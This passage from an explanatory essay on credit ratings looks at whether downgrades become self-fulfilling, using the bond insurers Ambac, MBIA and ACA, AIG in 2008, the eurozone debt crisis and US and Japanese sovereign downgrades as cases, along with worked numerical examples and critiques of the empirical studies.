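Investors may want agencies to wait in such cases. Moody's consulted more than twenty asset managers in early 2002. According to Diaz, they wanted borrowers to have a chance to fix correctable problems. They also wanted stable ratings, but asked for faster reviews when circumstances changed.

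Kraft finds, in work cited by Manso, that agencies are reluctant to downgrade borrowers with triggers, which suggests that such hesitation is not limited to Enron. This reluctance does not by itself show that the ratings are too high, because an agency that keeps a rating high may be choosing the soft equilibrium, in which that rating proves accurate. If the agency is instead protecting a client or avoiding blame, borrowers with triggers should default more often than other borrowers with the same rating. Comparing default rates would therefore be a better test of bias than counting downgrades.

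## Bond insurers, 2007–08: companies whose product was their own rating

Bond insurers depended on their ratings even more directly than Enron did, because the rating was what they sold. Ambac and MBIA, the two largest, guaranteed the bonds of weaker borrowers, and the agencies then gave those bonds the insurer's own AAA rating. When an agency downgrades a bond insurer, it is predicting that the insurer will be less able to pay claims, but it is also taking away the product that would have earned the money to pay them. By the end of 2008 most bond insurers had lost their AAA ratings. They had also guaranteed many American mortgage securities, so they would have suffered heavy losses whatever the agencies did.

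### What a guarantee is worth at AAA and at AA

Ambac's annual report for 2008 (*Form 10-K*) explains that a borrower buys insurance if the premium costs less than the interest it saves. Suppose ten-year municipal bonds yield 4% if they are rated AAA, 4.3% if AA and 4.5% if A. A city rated A that borrows $100 million saves $500,000 a year with a guarantee from an AAA insurer. Discounted at 4%, that saving is worth $4.1 million today. With an AA insurer, the city saves only $200,000 a year, worth $1.6 million. In this example, the insurer needs $2 million to cover expected claims, expenses and a return on its capital.

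| City's own rating | Insurer's cost | Value to the city if the insurer is AAA | Value to the city if the insurer is AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | $1m | $2.4m | nothing |
| A | $2m | $4.1m | $1.6m |
| BBB | $4m | $8.1m | $5.7m |

The AAA insurer can sell to all three cities at a profit. After a downgrade to AA, it can sell only to the weakest city, at less than half the margin.

Buyers also care whether the rating will last, because a guarantee may run for decades. Doubt about Ambac's rating was enough to stop almost all its new business after November 2007, two months before any of the big three agencies downgraded it.

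But an insurer that cannot sell new policies does not have to default. In this state, called run-off, it keeps its capital, collects some premiums on old policies, and owes nothing until the bonds it has guaranteed go unpaid. A downgrade makes default more likely mainly by removing future profits, discouraging investors from supplying new capital, and setting off rating triggers.

### ACA and the banks that waived their rights

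ACA, a smaller insurer, sold protection to banks, much of it on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). These are securities backed by pools of other debts, in this case largely mortgage bonds. Because ACA was rated only A, the banks insisted on a clause requiring it to post collateral if its rating fell. *ACA Capital* (2007), a post on the finance blog Calculated Risk, quotes a press report in which ACA's treasurer confirmed that an S&P downgrade would make the company insolvent.

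On 19 December 2007 S&P cut ACA by twelve notches, from A to CCC. In S&P's stress test, ACA lost nearly $2.2 billion, against a capital cushion of about $650 million, according to the S&P report quoted by Calculated Risk (2007). ACA had paid very little in claims by then, as the bond analyst Abrams pointed out in *ACA Staggers, But Underlying Credits OK*. But ACA's managers had said that any rating below A- would oblige it to post $1.7 billion in collateral, which it did not have. A moderate downgrade to BBB would therefore have been as inaccurate for ACA as for Enron.

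ACA did not fail that day because the banks waived their rights to demand collateral and end the contracts, as *CFO* reported. They kept renewing the waiver, and a fourth agreement ran to the end of May 2008, according to The Bond Buyer's *ACA Capital Forbearance Extended Until May 30, 2008*. The banks gave up little by waiting, since ACA could not have paid them and its bankruptcy might have left them with less. A trigger is less dangerous when the creditors who can use it are able to negotiate with each other, as Korea's lenders did in January 1998.

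The waivers did not restore the value of ACA's guarantees. Merrill Lynch wrote down $1.9 billion in January. The Canadian bank CIBC had warned of a charge of up to $2 billion, and Fitch put CIBC's AA- rating on review, as ProgramBusiness' *Credit Rating Downgrade of ACA Financial Could Reverberate Across Market* reported.

### Paying to keep AAA

The agencies sometimes told an insurer how much new capital would preserve its rating. Fitch asked Ambac to raise $1 billion. Ambac announced a plan to do so but dropped it after Moody's put Ambac's rating on review, according to The Bond Buyer's *Ambac Reports $3.3B Losses in 4Q*. Fitch cut Ambac to AA on 18 January 2008.

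MBIA raised $1 billion by selling notes on 11 January 2008. Fitch affirmed MBIA's AAA rating on 16 January, Moody's opened a review the next day, and Fitch opened its own on 5 February. In a letter that March, MBIA (2008) complained that the only notable event between Fitch's affirmation and its review was that the other agencies had started reviews.

A published capital target has an advantage over an ordinary rating because it shows investors how much capital the insurer needs to keep its rating. Raising that capital also makes the insurer sounder, since the new money can pay claims. But investors will supply the money only if they expect the rating to last. Suppose an insurer needs $1 billion, and the shares it offers will be worth $1.5 billion if it keeps AAA and $300 million if it does not. Investors break even only if the chance of keeping AAA is at least about 58%. A review by a second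 agency can push their estimate below that. The sale then fails, and the first agency downgrades the insurer for lack of capital.

Ambac tried again in March 2008 and raised $1.5 billion, mostly by selling about 185 million shares at $6.75. The buyers then held nearly two-thirds of the company's shares. Moody's and S&P kept Ambac's rating at AAA until June. On 30 June the shares closed at $1.34, 80% below the March price. The agencies' capital targets had not protected the buyers, because each agency set its own target and estimates of mortgage losses kept rising.

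Ambac later had a similar problem when it wanted to start a separate municipal insurer, Everspan, partly with its own capital and partly with capital from outsiders. The agencies' main requirement for a good rating was the outside capital. Wisconsin's insurance regulator would not let Ambac contribute its share unless Everspan was rated at least AA by S&P and A2 by Moody's, so each party was waiting for another to commit.

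### The June 2008 downgrades

S&P cut Ambac and MBIA to AA on 5 June. Two weeks later Moody's cut Ambac from Aaa to Aa3 and MBIA from Aaa to A2. Feedback seems to have influenced both Moody's decisions. *Ambac, MBIA finally succumb to S&P downgrade, Moody's to follow suit* reports that Moody's, in announcing its review of Ambac, mentioned the company's "significantly constrained new business prospects". Those prospects were poor largely because buyers doubted the rating. MBIA called its own downgrade baffling, since Moody's had described MBIA's capital as consistent with an Aa rating. The decision makes more sense if one assumes that a company that can't sell its product will earn less and find it harder to raise money.

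The downgrades also set off triggers, mostly in a side business where both companies took deposits from municipalities and other clients under investment agreements that guaranteed a return. After a downgrade, many clients could demand collateral or their money back. Insurance Journal (2008) reported that MBIA faced $2.9 billion in possible repayments and $4.5 billion in collateral, and had $15.2 billion of assets available to meet them. The Bond Buyer's *MBIA Says It Can Cover GIC Termination Payments* reported that by September MBIA held $8.1 billion in cash and government securities, against possible repayments of up to $7.9 billion if Moody's cut its rating by several more notches.

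Ambac was less prepared. It expected a further cut to leave it $3.2 billion short, according to The Bond Buyer's *Moody's Drops Ambac Insurer Rating* (2008). When Moody's lowered it to Baa1 on 5 November, the Wisconsin regulator allowed Ambac's insurance company to buy up to $3 billion of securities from the investment business and to lend it more money. Ambac met the demands with money that would otherwise have been available to pay claims.

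### Cities, auctions and banks

The insurers' downgrades affected municipal borrowers even though the borrowers' own finances had not changed. On 27 June 2008 the City of San Diego (2008) notified investors that some of its bonds had been downgraded along with Ambac and MBIA. Nationally, the insured share of new long-term municipal bonds fell from 46.9% in 2007 to 18.7% in 2008.

The damage was greatest where interest rates reset often. Holders of auction-rate securities, long-term bonds with interest set at regular auctions, could normally sell at the next auction. Many relied on the insurer's AAA rating and had never studied the borrower. When buyers stayed away in early 2008, interest rates on many of these bonds rose sharply, and cities hurried to replace them with fixed-rate debt. Refinancing rose from $76 billion in 2007 to $175 billion in 2008, while borrowing for new purposes fell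 from $351 billion to $212 billion. The insurers' troubles do not account for all of this, because general market conditions were also poor.

The insurers bore some of the cost themselves. Ambac had swap contracts that required it to pay the interest rate on certain insured bonds, so its payments rose when doubts about Ambac pushed up those rates. At the end of 2008, bond insurers, including Ambac itself, guaranteed about 36% of Ambac's investments.

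Downgrades of bond insurers also lowered the ratings of the securities they had guaranteed, according to staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. Firms holding those securities then needed more capital, and money market funds that could hold only highly rated assets had to sell them.

### Mortgage losses and downgrade losses

Whether homeowners paid their mortgages did not depend on a bond insurer's rating, so the claims on mortgage guarantees are good evidence of what would have happened without the downgrades. Ambac's charge for claims on insurance policies, including claims it expected to pay later, rose from $256 million in 2007 to $2.2 billion in 2008 and $2.8 billion in 2009, according to its later accounts. At the end of 2008, it also expected to lose $3.7 billion on guarantees written as derivatives. PropertyCasualty360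 (2009) reported that Ambac's insurance company then had only about $3.5 billion of capital left.

These are estimates, but Ambac had little reason to exaggerate them. According to its *Quarterly report for the period ended June 30, 2008* (2008), Ambac had to change its method for second mortgages halfway through 2008 because so many borrowers were missing payments. Moody's cut Ambac to Ba3 in April 2009, mainly because it expected larger mortgage losses. That summer S&P cut it to CC after Ambac announced another $2.4 billion of expected losses, which might have wiped out its capital, according to The Bond Buyer's *S&P Cuts Ambac to CC from BBB*. Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy in November 2010. It is hard to see how Ambac could have deserved AAA in 2008, even if no agency had downgraded it.

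MBIA's case is less clear. On its second-quarter results call, it told investors that the June downgrades had forced it to sell assets at a loss of $306 million, which it would have avoided by holding them to maturity. By the third quarter, MBIA put the cost of protecting itself against further downgrades at about $750 million. *Moody's cuts Ambac Rating* (Calculated Risk, 2008) reports that MBIA set aside $961 million in the same quarter for guarantees on home-equity loans. Downgrade-related losses and losses on guarantees were therefore of similar size for a time, but managers had an interest in blaming the agencies, and some of the assets might have lost value anyway.

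Neither figure includes the business MBIA could no longer win, which was probably the larger cost. PropertyCasualty360's *Ambac 4Q Results Lead to Moody's Review* (2009) reports that MBIA moved its municipal guarantees into a separate company in February 2009. The split suggests that MBIA thought its municipal business could still succeed if buyers did not have to worry about mortgages.

Two competitors, Assured Guaranty and Financial Security Assurance, had guaranteed far fewer mortgage CDOs. Both were still rated AAA in mid-2008, and they wrote most of that year's municipal insurance. Moody's downgraded them in November, but only to the Aa range, and they continued to find customers. Judging by its published totals, Ambac guaranteed only about $1.6 billion of the $72 billion of public bonds insured nationally in 2008. If a general panic about bond insurers had been the main cause, it would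 probably have closed these two competitors as well.

### AIG, September 2008

AIG was a huge, diversified insurance group that did not depend on selling its rating to cities, but its AIG Financial Products unit had guaranteed CDOs through credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a debt defaults. AIG had to post collateral if the CDOs lost value or if its own rating fell. Losing its AAA rating in 2005 had already forced it to post $1.16 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Credit rating woes sent AIG spiraling*. *AIG secures £20 billion bridge loan, but still downgraded* reports that in August 2008 AIG estimated a one-notch cut by both Moody's and S&P would require another $13.3 billion.

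AIG was in trouble before the rating agencies downgraded it. *September 2008*, a chapter of the FCIC's final report, describes how on Friday 12 September AIG could renew only part of its maturing short-term debt, and some banks refused to lend to it even against collateral. Over the weekend a group of investors offered $30 billion, but only if the agencies promised to keep AIG at AA-. AIG's board rejected the offer as inadequate. On Monday, hours after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, S&P cut AIG by three notches to A-, and Moody's and Fitch cut it by two.

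The downgrades left AIG needing another $20 billion, according to *Review of Federal Reserve System Financial Assistance to American International Group, Inc* (2011), by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. By Sunday, AIG had already estimated that it needed at least $35 billion, allowing for an expected downgrade. The downgrades clearly worsened the run, but AIG would probably have needed rescuing without them, given its losses and the market's reaction to Lehman's collapse. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

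ACA's bank counterparties had waived their claims, but AIG's did not. AIG still had cash to pay out, so each bank had reason to collect before the others, and after Lehman failed, few wanted to wait.

The rescue then threatened AIG's rating again, because the Federal Reserve's loan added to the company's debt. In November the Treasury bought $40 billion of preferred shares so that AIG could repay part of the loan. GAO considers this critical to keeping AIG's rating. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also financed the purchase of CDOs from AIG's trading partners, who in return cancelled their swaps, so a further downgrade could no longer trigger collateral calls on those contracts.

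## The eurozone, 2010–12: did downgrades drive the debt crisis?

Governments took on heavy debts in the financial crisis of 2008, and from late 2009 lenders began to doubt whether some eurozone countries could repay. A eurozone government borrows in euros but cannot create them, so, like Korea with its dollar loans, it depends on lenders to renew its debt. Between 2010 and 2012 Greece, Ireland and Portugal lost their investment-grade ratings and their access to the bond market, and Spain and Italy came close to losing both. European leaders blamed the rating agencies. Economists have tested this claim with far more data than they had for East Asia but still disagree.

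### Downgrades, yields and rescues

On 20 October 2009 a new Greek government announced that its predecessor had understated the budget deficit. Fitch cut Greece's rating to A- two days later and to BBB+ on 8 December (El-Shagi and von Schweinitz, 2016, *The joint dynamics of sovereign ratings and government bond yields*). On 23 April 2010 Greece asked the other eurozone countries and the IMF for emergency loans. S&P cut Greece's rating by three notches to BB+ on 27 April, the first junk rating for a eurozone member. The lenders agreed on a €110 billion package on 2 May.

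Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy, the leaders of Germany and France, complained in a joint letter on 6 May that an agency had downgraded Greece before the terms of the rescue were known. They called for reflection on the agencies' role in spreading crises. S&P's decision looks reasonable in hindsight, because Greece's private lenders gave up more than half the face value of their bonds in March 2012 despite the rescue. But the official loans allowed Greece to repay in full the lenders whose bonds came due in May 2010.

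The table sets some of the largest downgrades beside the country's ten-year bond yield. The yields are monthly averages, to the nearest half point.

| Date | Downgrade | Yield, month before | Same month | Month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2010 | Greece, BBB+ to BB+ (S&P) | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| 17 December 2010 | Ireland, Aa2 to Baa1 (Moody's) | 8% | 8.5% | 9% |
| 5 July 2011 | Portugal, Baa1 to Ba2 (Moody's) | 11% | 12% | 11% |
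| 13 January 2012 | Italy, A to BBB+ (S&P) | 7% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| 13 January 2012 | Spain, AA- to A (S&P) | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5% |

S&P downgraded nine eurozone countries on 13 January 2012. France and Austria lost their AAA ratings, and Portugal and Cyprus fell to junk. Yet Italian and Spanish yields were lower a month later, probably because the European Central Bank (ECB) had started making three-year loans to commercial banks in December, and the banks used some of the money to buy government bonds. The downgrades may still have kept yields higher than they would have been, but they did not set off a spiral of rising yields.

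Greece, Ireland and Portugal all asked for a rescue before any of the big three agencies cut them to junk. Greece asked four days before its cut. Ireland asked in November 2010 and Portugal in April 2011, and neither was cut to junk until July 2011. So the loss of investment grade cannot explain why these countries lost access to the market, though earlier downgrades may have contributed. For example, S&P cut Portugal's rating twice in the two weeks before its request, but its parliament had also just rejected the government's budget cuts.

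### Why it is hard to separate the downgrade from the news

Suppose a government admits on Monday that its deficit is twice as large as it had reported, and lenders raise its bond yield from 5% to 6.2%. On Thursday an agency cites the same figures and cuts the rating by two notches, after which the yield rises to 6.5%. In monthly data, the downgrade coincides with a rise of 1.5 points, but it may have caused as little as 0.3 points of that.

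An event study tries to isolate the effect of a downgrade by looking only at the day it is announced. As in East Asia, the estimate is too small if lenders saw the downgrade coming. It can be too large if other news arrives that day. When S&P downgraded Greece on 27 April 2010, it also cut Portugal by two notches, so the rise in Portuguese yields that day does not show how much the Greek downgrade affected Portugal.

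Another approach tests whether past ratings help to predict yields. As in the East Asian studies, such tests show only which moved first, and the way the data are dated can make even that order wrong. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz use the rating on the first day of each month and the average yield over the whole month. Portugal was downgraded on 5 July 2011, so the downgrade first appears in their data on 1 August. Any rise in the July yield that the downgrade caused therefore appears to have come before it.

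On 10 November 2011, S&P mistakenly told some subscribers that it had downgraded France, and took nearly two hours to correct the error. French bonds had their worst day since before the launch of the euro. The message contained no news about France's finances, so the episode is good evidence that a downgrade can raise yields by itself. However, other bad news from the eurozone also contributed to the day's losses, and an effect that lasts a few hours costs a government very little.

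### Were the downgrades excessive?

Gärtner, Griesbach and Jung (2011), in *PIGS or Lambs?*, took a third approach, similar to the one Ferri and colleagues used for East Asia. They used yearly data on 26 mostly rich countries from 1999 to 2010 to estimate how Fitch's ratings depended on income, growth, inflation, the budget, public debt and the previous year's bond yield. In 2009 and 2010, Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain had ratings 2.3 notches lower than other countries with the same figures. Allowing for permanent differences between countries shrank the gap to 1.3 notches.

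They then tested whether this unexplained markdown affected spreads over German bonds. Each unexplained notch was associated with a spread 1.35 percentage points higher, or about 3.1 points higher for the full 2.3 notches. They conclude that arbitrary downgrades could start a self-fulfilling process and push even fairly healthy countries towards default.

The second step is much weaker than it looks, because the estimated markdown is the same 2.3 notches for all four countries in both years and zero for every other country and year. The calculation therefore shows only that these four countries paid about 3.1 points more in 2009 and 2010 than their predicted ratings would suggest. Anything else that worried lenders about them, such as Irish banks' losses, would produce the same result. It is also suspicious that a notch of the markdown seems to matter over three times as much as one explained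 by the economic figures, which goes with only 0.42 points.

The estimate for the remaining unexplained differences is more informative, because these vary from country to country. A rating one notch lower than predicted went with a spread 0.23 points higher, even after allowing directly for the economic figures. But this too could reflect information that both Fitch and lenders had and the model lacked. Gärtner and colleagues also tested weekly data for the four countries, and found results consistent with ratings leading spreads in all four and spreads leading ratings in only two. They acknowledge that their findings depend heavily on whether their model accurately describes how Fitch works.

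A later version of the research shows this problem more clearly. Researchers at the University of St. Gallen compared the downgrades that took place with those that economic indicators justified.

| Country | Notches justified | Notches lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ireland | 1.5 | 7 |
| Portugal | 0.5 | 8 |
| Greece | 0.14 | 12 |

The Greek figure is hard to believe. It implies that Greece should have kept a rating of about A, although its government had misreported its deficit, its economy was shrinking and it was about to impose larger losses on lenders than any government before it. One could defend the figure only by arguing that the downgrades caused nearly all of this. It seems more likely that a formula fitted mainly to calm years in rich countries cannot detect when a government is close to default. If so, it may also understate the danger in Ireland and Portugal.

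### The search for a tipping point

If downgrades can drive a country into default, there should be a tipping point like the one in the loan example. In *Rating agencies, self-fulfilling prophecy and multiple equilibria?*, Gärtner and Griesbach (2012) looked for one by estimating two curves, one for the yield that lenders charge at each rating and one for the rating that agencies assign at each yield. A rating and a yield confirm each other where the curves cross.

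Gärtner and Griesbach found that each further downgrade raises the yield by more than the last, which bends the lenders' curve enough to cross the other curve twice. One crossing is stable, with an excellent rating and a low yield, while the other is the tipping point beyond which the country slides towards insolvency. In the published version (2017), they advise governments to stay well within the A range.

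El-Shagi and von Schweinitz drew the same two curves and reached the opposite conclusion. They used monthly data from 1980 onwards on 46 rich and developing countries. Their curves cross only once, at a rating of AA- and a yield of about 2.5%. At lower ratings, lenders charge so little that the agencies would tend to raise the rating again. They re-estimated the curves many times on simulated data, and in 98% of these re-estimates yields pushed ratings upwards from every level below A-.

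The larger sample is an advantage, because few rich countries had low ratings before 2010, so Gärtner and Griesbach must have drawn much of their evidence about low ratings from the crisis they wanted to explain. But a curve that describes 46 countries over several decades may not describe a eurozone country in 2011. The upward pull that El-Shagi and von Schweinitz found is also far too slow to help a government that has to repay a bond next month. In their simulations, a country in default typically needs about 80 years to climb back to AA-.

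Their results do not clear the agencies entirely. Downgrades tend to come in clusters, and two in successive months raise the chance of a third from 1% to 44%, before counting any effect of yields. Downgrades at the bottom of the scale also raise yields, by up to about 3 percentage points for a fall from B+ to B- and by more than 12 for a fall from B- to CCC. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on yields at higher ratings.

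El-Shagi and von Schweinitz also simulated what normally follows downgrades like those Greece received up to June 2010. Greek ratings and yields stayed close to the simulation until the end of that year, then became far worse. They attribute the deterioration to the recession and political opposition to reform, which is plausible, but the test shows only that the usual feedback was too weak to ruin Greece. It could not show whether Greece had entered a spiral that few countries ever enter. Url (2012), in *Rating Agencies*, examined four countries on Europe's periphery separately, from 1994 to 2011, and also found no evidence of a vicious circle.

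A debt spiral driven by interest costs should be slow because, as El-Shagi and von Schweinitz point out, a government pays the higher rate only on new borrowing. Suppose its debt equals a year's national income, a seventh of the debt falls due each year, and a series of downgrades adds 3 percentage points to its yield. The extra cost is about 0.4% of national income in the first year and 1.3% in the third. The government has time to respond unless lenders refuse to refinance its maturing bonds.

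### Spreads that rose faster than debt

De Grauwe and Ji (2013), in *Self-fulfilling crises in the Eurozone*, tested for panic without using ratings, because agencies react to spreads and including ratings would have made the spreads look better explained than they were. They related the spreads of ten eurozone countries from 2000 to late 2011 to debt, growth, competitiveness and the balance of payments, then measured how far spreads moved each quarter for reasons these variables could not explain.

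By the third quarter of 2011, the unexplained part had reached about 5 percentage points for Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain, compared with about 1 point for a group of stronger countries and Italy. De Grauwe and Ji found nothing similar in 14 countries with their own currencies, and concluded that investors in eurozone bonds had become fearful.

Some of this fear came from the agreement Merkel and Sarkozy made at Deauville on 18 October 2010 that private lenders should share the losses in future rescues. The unexplained part first became statistically significant in that quarter. The agreement gave lenders good reason to demand more interest, even though no country's debt had changed, but De Grauwe and Ji's method would count their whole response as sentiment.

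The same difficulty affects the evidence on Greek bonds. Lagi and Bar-Yam report that the bonds' price fell from 57% to 21% of face value between July and December 2011, much faster than the economy could explain, and suggest trend-following or manipulation as possible causes. But eurozone leaders announced in July that private lenders would lose about a fifth of their money, and raised this to half the face value in October. Those decisions may explain much of the fall.

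High spreads could also damage a country by leading its government to cut its budget. In a column for the economics website VoxEU, De Grauwe and Ji report that the countries with the highest spreads in 2011 cut their budgets the most, and then had the deepest recessions and the largest increases in debt relative to income. If panic caused the high spreads, it also helped to create the weak economies that seemed to justify it. However, the countries with the worst finances would have had high spreads and large cuts even without panic.

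None of this shows that the agencies caused the panic. Italian and Spanish spreads rose from below 1 percentage point in 2010 to more than 5 by the summer of 2012, according to Foco Económico's *Self-fullfilling Profecies in Sovereign Debt Markets*, and none of the big three agencies rated either country junk.

### Did the Greek downgrades spread?

Arezki, Candelon and Sy (2011), in *Sovereign Rating News and Financial Markets Spillovers*, studied how a downgrade of one country affected others. Fitch's cut of Greece to BBB+ in December 2009 raised the cost of insuring against default by Greece and several other eurozone countries. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz note that the effects varied widely between cases, which makes it hard to generalize. De Santis (2012), in *The Euro Area Sovereign Debt Crisis*, followed the effects over a longer period and found that Greek downgrades raised spreads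 mainly in countries with weak public finances.

Aizenman, Binici and Hutchison (2013), in *Credit ratings and the pricing of sovereign debt during the euro crisis*, found less sign of contagion. They used monthly data on 26 European Union countries from January 2005 to August 2012. After allowing for economic conditions, they found that a one-step improvement in a country's rating lowered the cost of insuring its debt by about 45 basis points on average. Downgrades in the five troubled countries seemed to raise this cost elsewhere in the eurozone, but the effect disappeared once Aizenman and colleagues allowed for changes in each country's own rating.

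Aizenman and colleagues provide good evidence against a lasting panic that spreads directly from a Greek downgrade to countries whose own ratings are unchanged, but they do not rule out contagion through the agencies' own decisions. Suppose a Greek downgrade leads the agencies to reassess Portugal and downgrade it two weeks later, and lenders respond only to the Portuguese rating. The Greek downgrade started the process, yet it will seem to have had no effect once the researcher controls for Portugal's rating.

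They also found that before the crisis, a given rating change had a modest effect that was similar across Europe. During the crisis the effect became much larger, especially in Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Among countries in the middle of the rating scale, it was greatest at BB+, just below investment grade. Kiff, Nowak and Schumacher (2012), in *Are Rating Agencies Powerful?*, similarly found that markets reacted to downgrades mainly when a country lost investment grade, and otherwise responded more to the warnings that came before. This suggests that rules and mandates tied to ratings caused much of the harm, since a downgrade that only conveyed information should matter at other points on the scale too.

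### The European Central Bank's promise

On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the ECB, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. On 6 September the ECB announced a programme to buy unlimited amounts of a troubled country's bonds if necessary. *From panic-driven austerity to symmetric macroeconomic policies in the eurozone* reports Draghi's explanation that large parts of the euro area were in "a bad equilibrium". Spreads fell sharply, although the ECB has never bought a bond under the programme.

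This is what the rollover game predicts if panic was the problem. A central bank willing to buy every bond gives the country enough reserves to survive even if all its lenders leave. No lender then needs to leave just because the others might, so the central bank does not have to buy anything.

De Grauwe and Ji point out in their VoxEU column that debt kept rising relative to income in every eurozone country after the promise, so better public finances cannot explain the fall in spreads. They also found that a country's spread in mid-2012 accounted for 97% of the variation in how far spreads then fell, which they took as a sign that spreads fell most where fear had been greatest.

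The 97% figure is weaker evidence than De Grauwe and Ji suggest. Suppose panic accounts for 5 points of one country's 6-point spread and 1 point of another's 3-point spread. Removing the panic would cut the first spread by 83% and the second by only 33%. De Grauwe and Ji found that spreads fell by about the same proportion everywhere, which fits their explanation only if panic made up a similar share of each country's spread. The same pattern would also fit any change that reduced lenders' expected losses by the same proportion in every country.

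The ECB's promise may have been such a change. Suppose a government has a 20% chance of becoming unable to pay, whatever lenders believe, and that lenders would then lose half their money. Their expected loss is 10%. If they think there is a 50% chance that the ECB would buy their bonds at full price before the government defaulted, the expected loss falls to 5%. The spread could then halve without any panic ending, and there would be an 80% chance that the ECB never had to buy the bonds.

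Saka, Fuertes and Kalotychou tested this explanation by comparing the cost of insuring the debt of ten eurozone countries in the year before the promise and the year after (summary for the World Economic Forum, 2015). If lenders had read the promise as a shared guarantee, spreads should have become too low for weak countries and too high for strong ones. Instead, as they explain on VoxEU, the spreads furthest out of line with economic conditions all belonged to weaker countries before the promise. This counts against the idea that the ECB simply moved risk from weak countries to strong ones, but a modest guarantee might be too small for the test to detect.

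A 2013 New Statesman article objected that what De Grauwe called panic was a rational response to the lack of a central bank willing to support governments. That is probably true, but it does not contradict the theory, because the lenders in the rollover game are also rational and a central bank's support would remove their reason to stop lending.

In *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises: A Quantitative Analysis*, Bocola and Dovis (2019) present more serious evidence against panic. They reasoned that a government afraid that lenders might suddenly refuse to lend would try to borrow for longer periods, so that less debt came due at once. A government with weak finances has different reasons for choosing between short and long loans, so its choices are evidence of the danger it faces. When they fitted a model based on this reasoning to Italian data for 2008–12, self-fulfilling fear accounted for little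 of the rise in spreads. The method assumes that the Italian treasury recognised the danger and was free to respond, although the model does allow for lenders' dislike of long-term risk.

The ECB's promise probably worked partly by ending a panic and partly by insuring lenders against real losses, but the evidence does not show which mattered more. Whatever harm the earlier downgrades had done, a poor rating was not enough to keep yields high once lenders expected the ECB to step in. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz cite a study by De Vries and De Haan, which found that weaker countries' yields fell quickly after the summer of 2012 while their ratings stayed very low. In October 2012 S&P cut Spain by two notches to BBB-, the lowest investment grade, yet by December the Spanish yield was about half a percentage point lower than in September.

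## The United States and Japan: downgrades without a funding crisis

The ECB's promise protected Spain from the effects of its poor rating in late 2012. The United States and Japan borrow in currencies that their own central banks create, so they don't need such a promise from anyone else. Both have lost their top rating from all three big agencies, and neither had trouble borrowing afterwards.

### Three cuts to the United States

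S&P cut the United States from AAA to AA+ on 5 August 2011, days after Congress ended a standoff over the debt ceiling, the legal limit on federal borrowing. Fitch put the country on watch in May 2023, during another standoff, and made the same cut on 1 August, according to FXEmpire's *United States Credit Ratings & Outlooks*. Moody's followed on 16 May 2025, saying that debt and interest ratios had risen to levels "significantly higher than similarly rated sovereigns", as MUFG's *A Closer Look at Moody's US AAA Downgrade* (2025) reports. Moody's expected the federal deficit to widen from 6.4% of national income in 2024 to nearly 9% by 2035, according to Axios' *Moody's cuts U.S. credit rating on growing debt burden* (2025).

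The table shows the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds around each cut.

| Downgrade | Last close before the news | First close after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P, 5 August 2011 | 2.58% | 2.40% | 2.0% |
| Fitch, 1 August 2023 | 4.05% | 4.08% | 4.2% |
| Moody's, 16 May 2025 | 4.43% | 4.46% | 4.5% |

The yield climbed to nearly 5% in the autumn of 2023, but the downgrade probably didn't cause the rise. The Treasury had announced larger bond sales in the same week as the downgrade, and investors came to expect high interest rates for longer. By the end of December the yield was below 4% again, though the rating had not changed.

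On the first trading day after S&P's cut, American shares fell by 6.7% and investors moved their money into the Treasury bonds that S&P had just downgraded. They feared a recession and worried about Italy and Spain, whose bonds the ECB began buying that day. A Treasury yield depends mostly on where investors expect the Federal Reserve to set interest rates over the life of the bond, and a recession would keep those rates low. The next day, the Federal Reserve said it expected to hold its rate near zero until at least mid-2013.

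The fall in yields doesn't prove that the downgrade had no effect. If the downgrade raised the chance of default by 0.1 percentage points a year, and lenders would lose a fifth of their money in a default, it would add 0.02 points to the yield. Nobody could detect that on a day when the yield fell by 0.18 points for other reasons.

### The two-trillion-dollar error

S&P showed the Treasury its draft a few hours before publishing. Treasury officials found that it overstated the debt expected in 2021 by $2 trillion, or 8% of that year's national income, according to International Business Times' *S&P's 'Credibility and Integrity' Questioned*. *S&P's $2 Trillion Error* (2011) explains that S&P used the wrong baseline. Congress's budget office had measured the savings in the new budget law against a forecast in which much federal spending grew only with inflation, but S&P subtracted those savings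 from a forecast in which the same spending grew faster.

S&P corrected the figures and announced the downgrade that evening. John Bellows, a Treasury official, complained in an article reprinted as *Standard and Poor's calamitous US$2 trillion mistake* (Bellows, 2011) that the agency had hastily replaced its economic rationale with a political one. S&P answered that its ratings cover the next three to five years, while the $2 trillion difference built up over ten, according to press reports quoted in Triad Watch's *$2 Trillion "Dispute Over 'Basic Math'", a Must Read Rating Cut Presentation* (2011). By S&P's figures, the correction lowered projected debt in 2015 only from 81% of national income to 79%. Economics One's *Treasury Versus S&P on the Downgrade* (2011) sided with S&P and denied that the difference was a mathematical error.

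S&P's answer is sound about the debt figures, but it doesn't fit well with the agency's earlier demand for $4 trillion of savings, which was itself a ten-year figure. The law fell about $2 trillion short of that demand with or without the error. The political reason was also serious, since Congress had just come close to preventing the Treasury from paying its bills.

At the end of 2026, every agency rates the United States one notch below the top, with a stable outlook. S&P affirmed its AA+ rating in June (Mackenzie 2026, *S&P keeps U.S. sovereign rating at AA+ with stable outlook*). It expects Congress to keep raising the debt ceiling because failing to do so would have severe consequences. Fitch affirmed its AA+ rating in August. Moody's left its rating at Aa1 after a review in November (Anadolu Ajansı, *Moody's ABD'ye yönelik periyodik incelemesini tamamladı*). Moody's put federal debt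 held by the public at $31.8 trillion, about 100% of national income, and expected interest to take 29% of federal revenue by 2036, up from 19.5%.

### Japan's downgrades and its letters of protest

Japan's ratings fell much further. The table lists cuts to its yen debt.

| Date | Agency | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 1998 | Moody's | Aaa to Aa1 |
| September 2000 | Moody's | Aa1 to Aa2 |
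| 22 February 2001 | S&P | AAA to AA+ |
| November 2001 | Fitch | AA+ to AA |
| 28 November 2001 | S&P | AA+ to AA |
| 4 December 2001 | Moody's | Aa2 to Aa3 |
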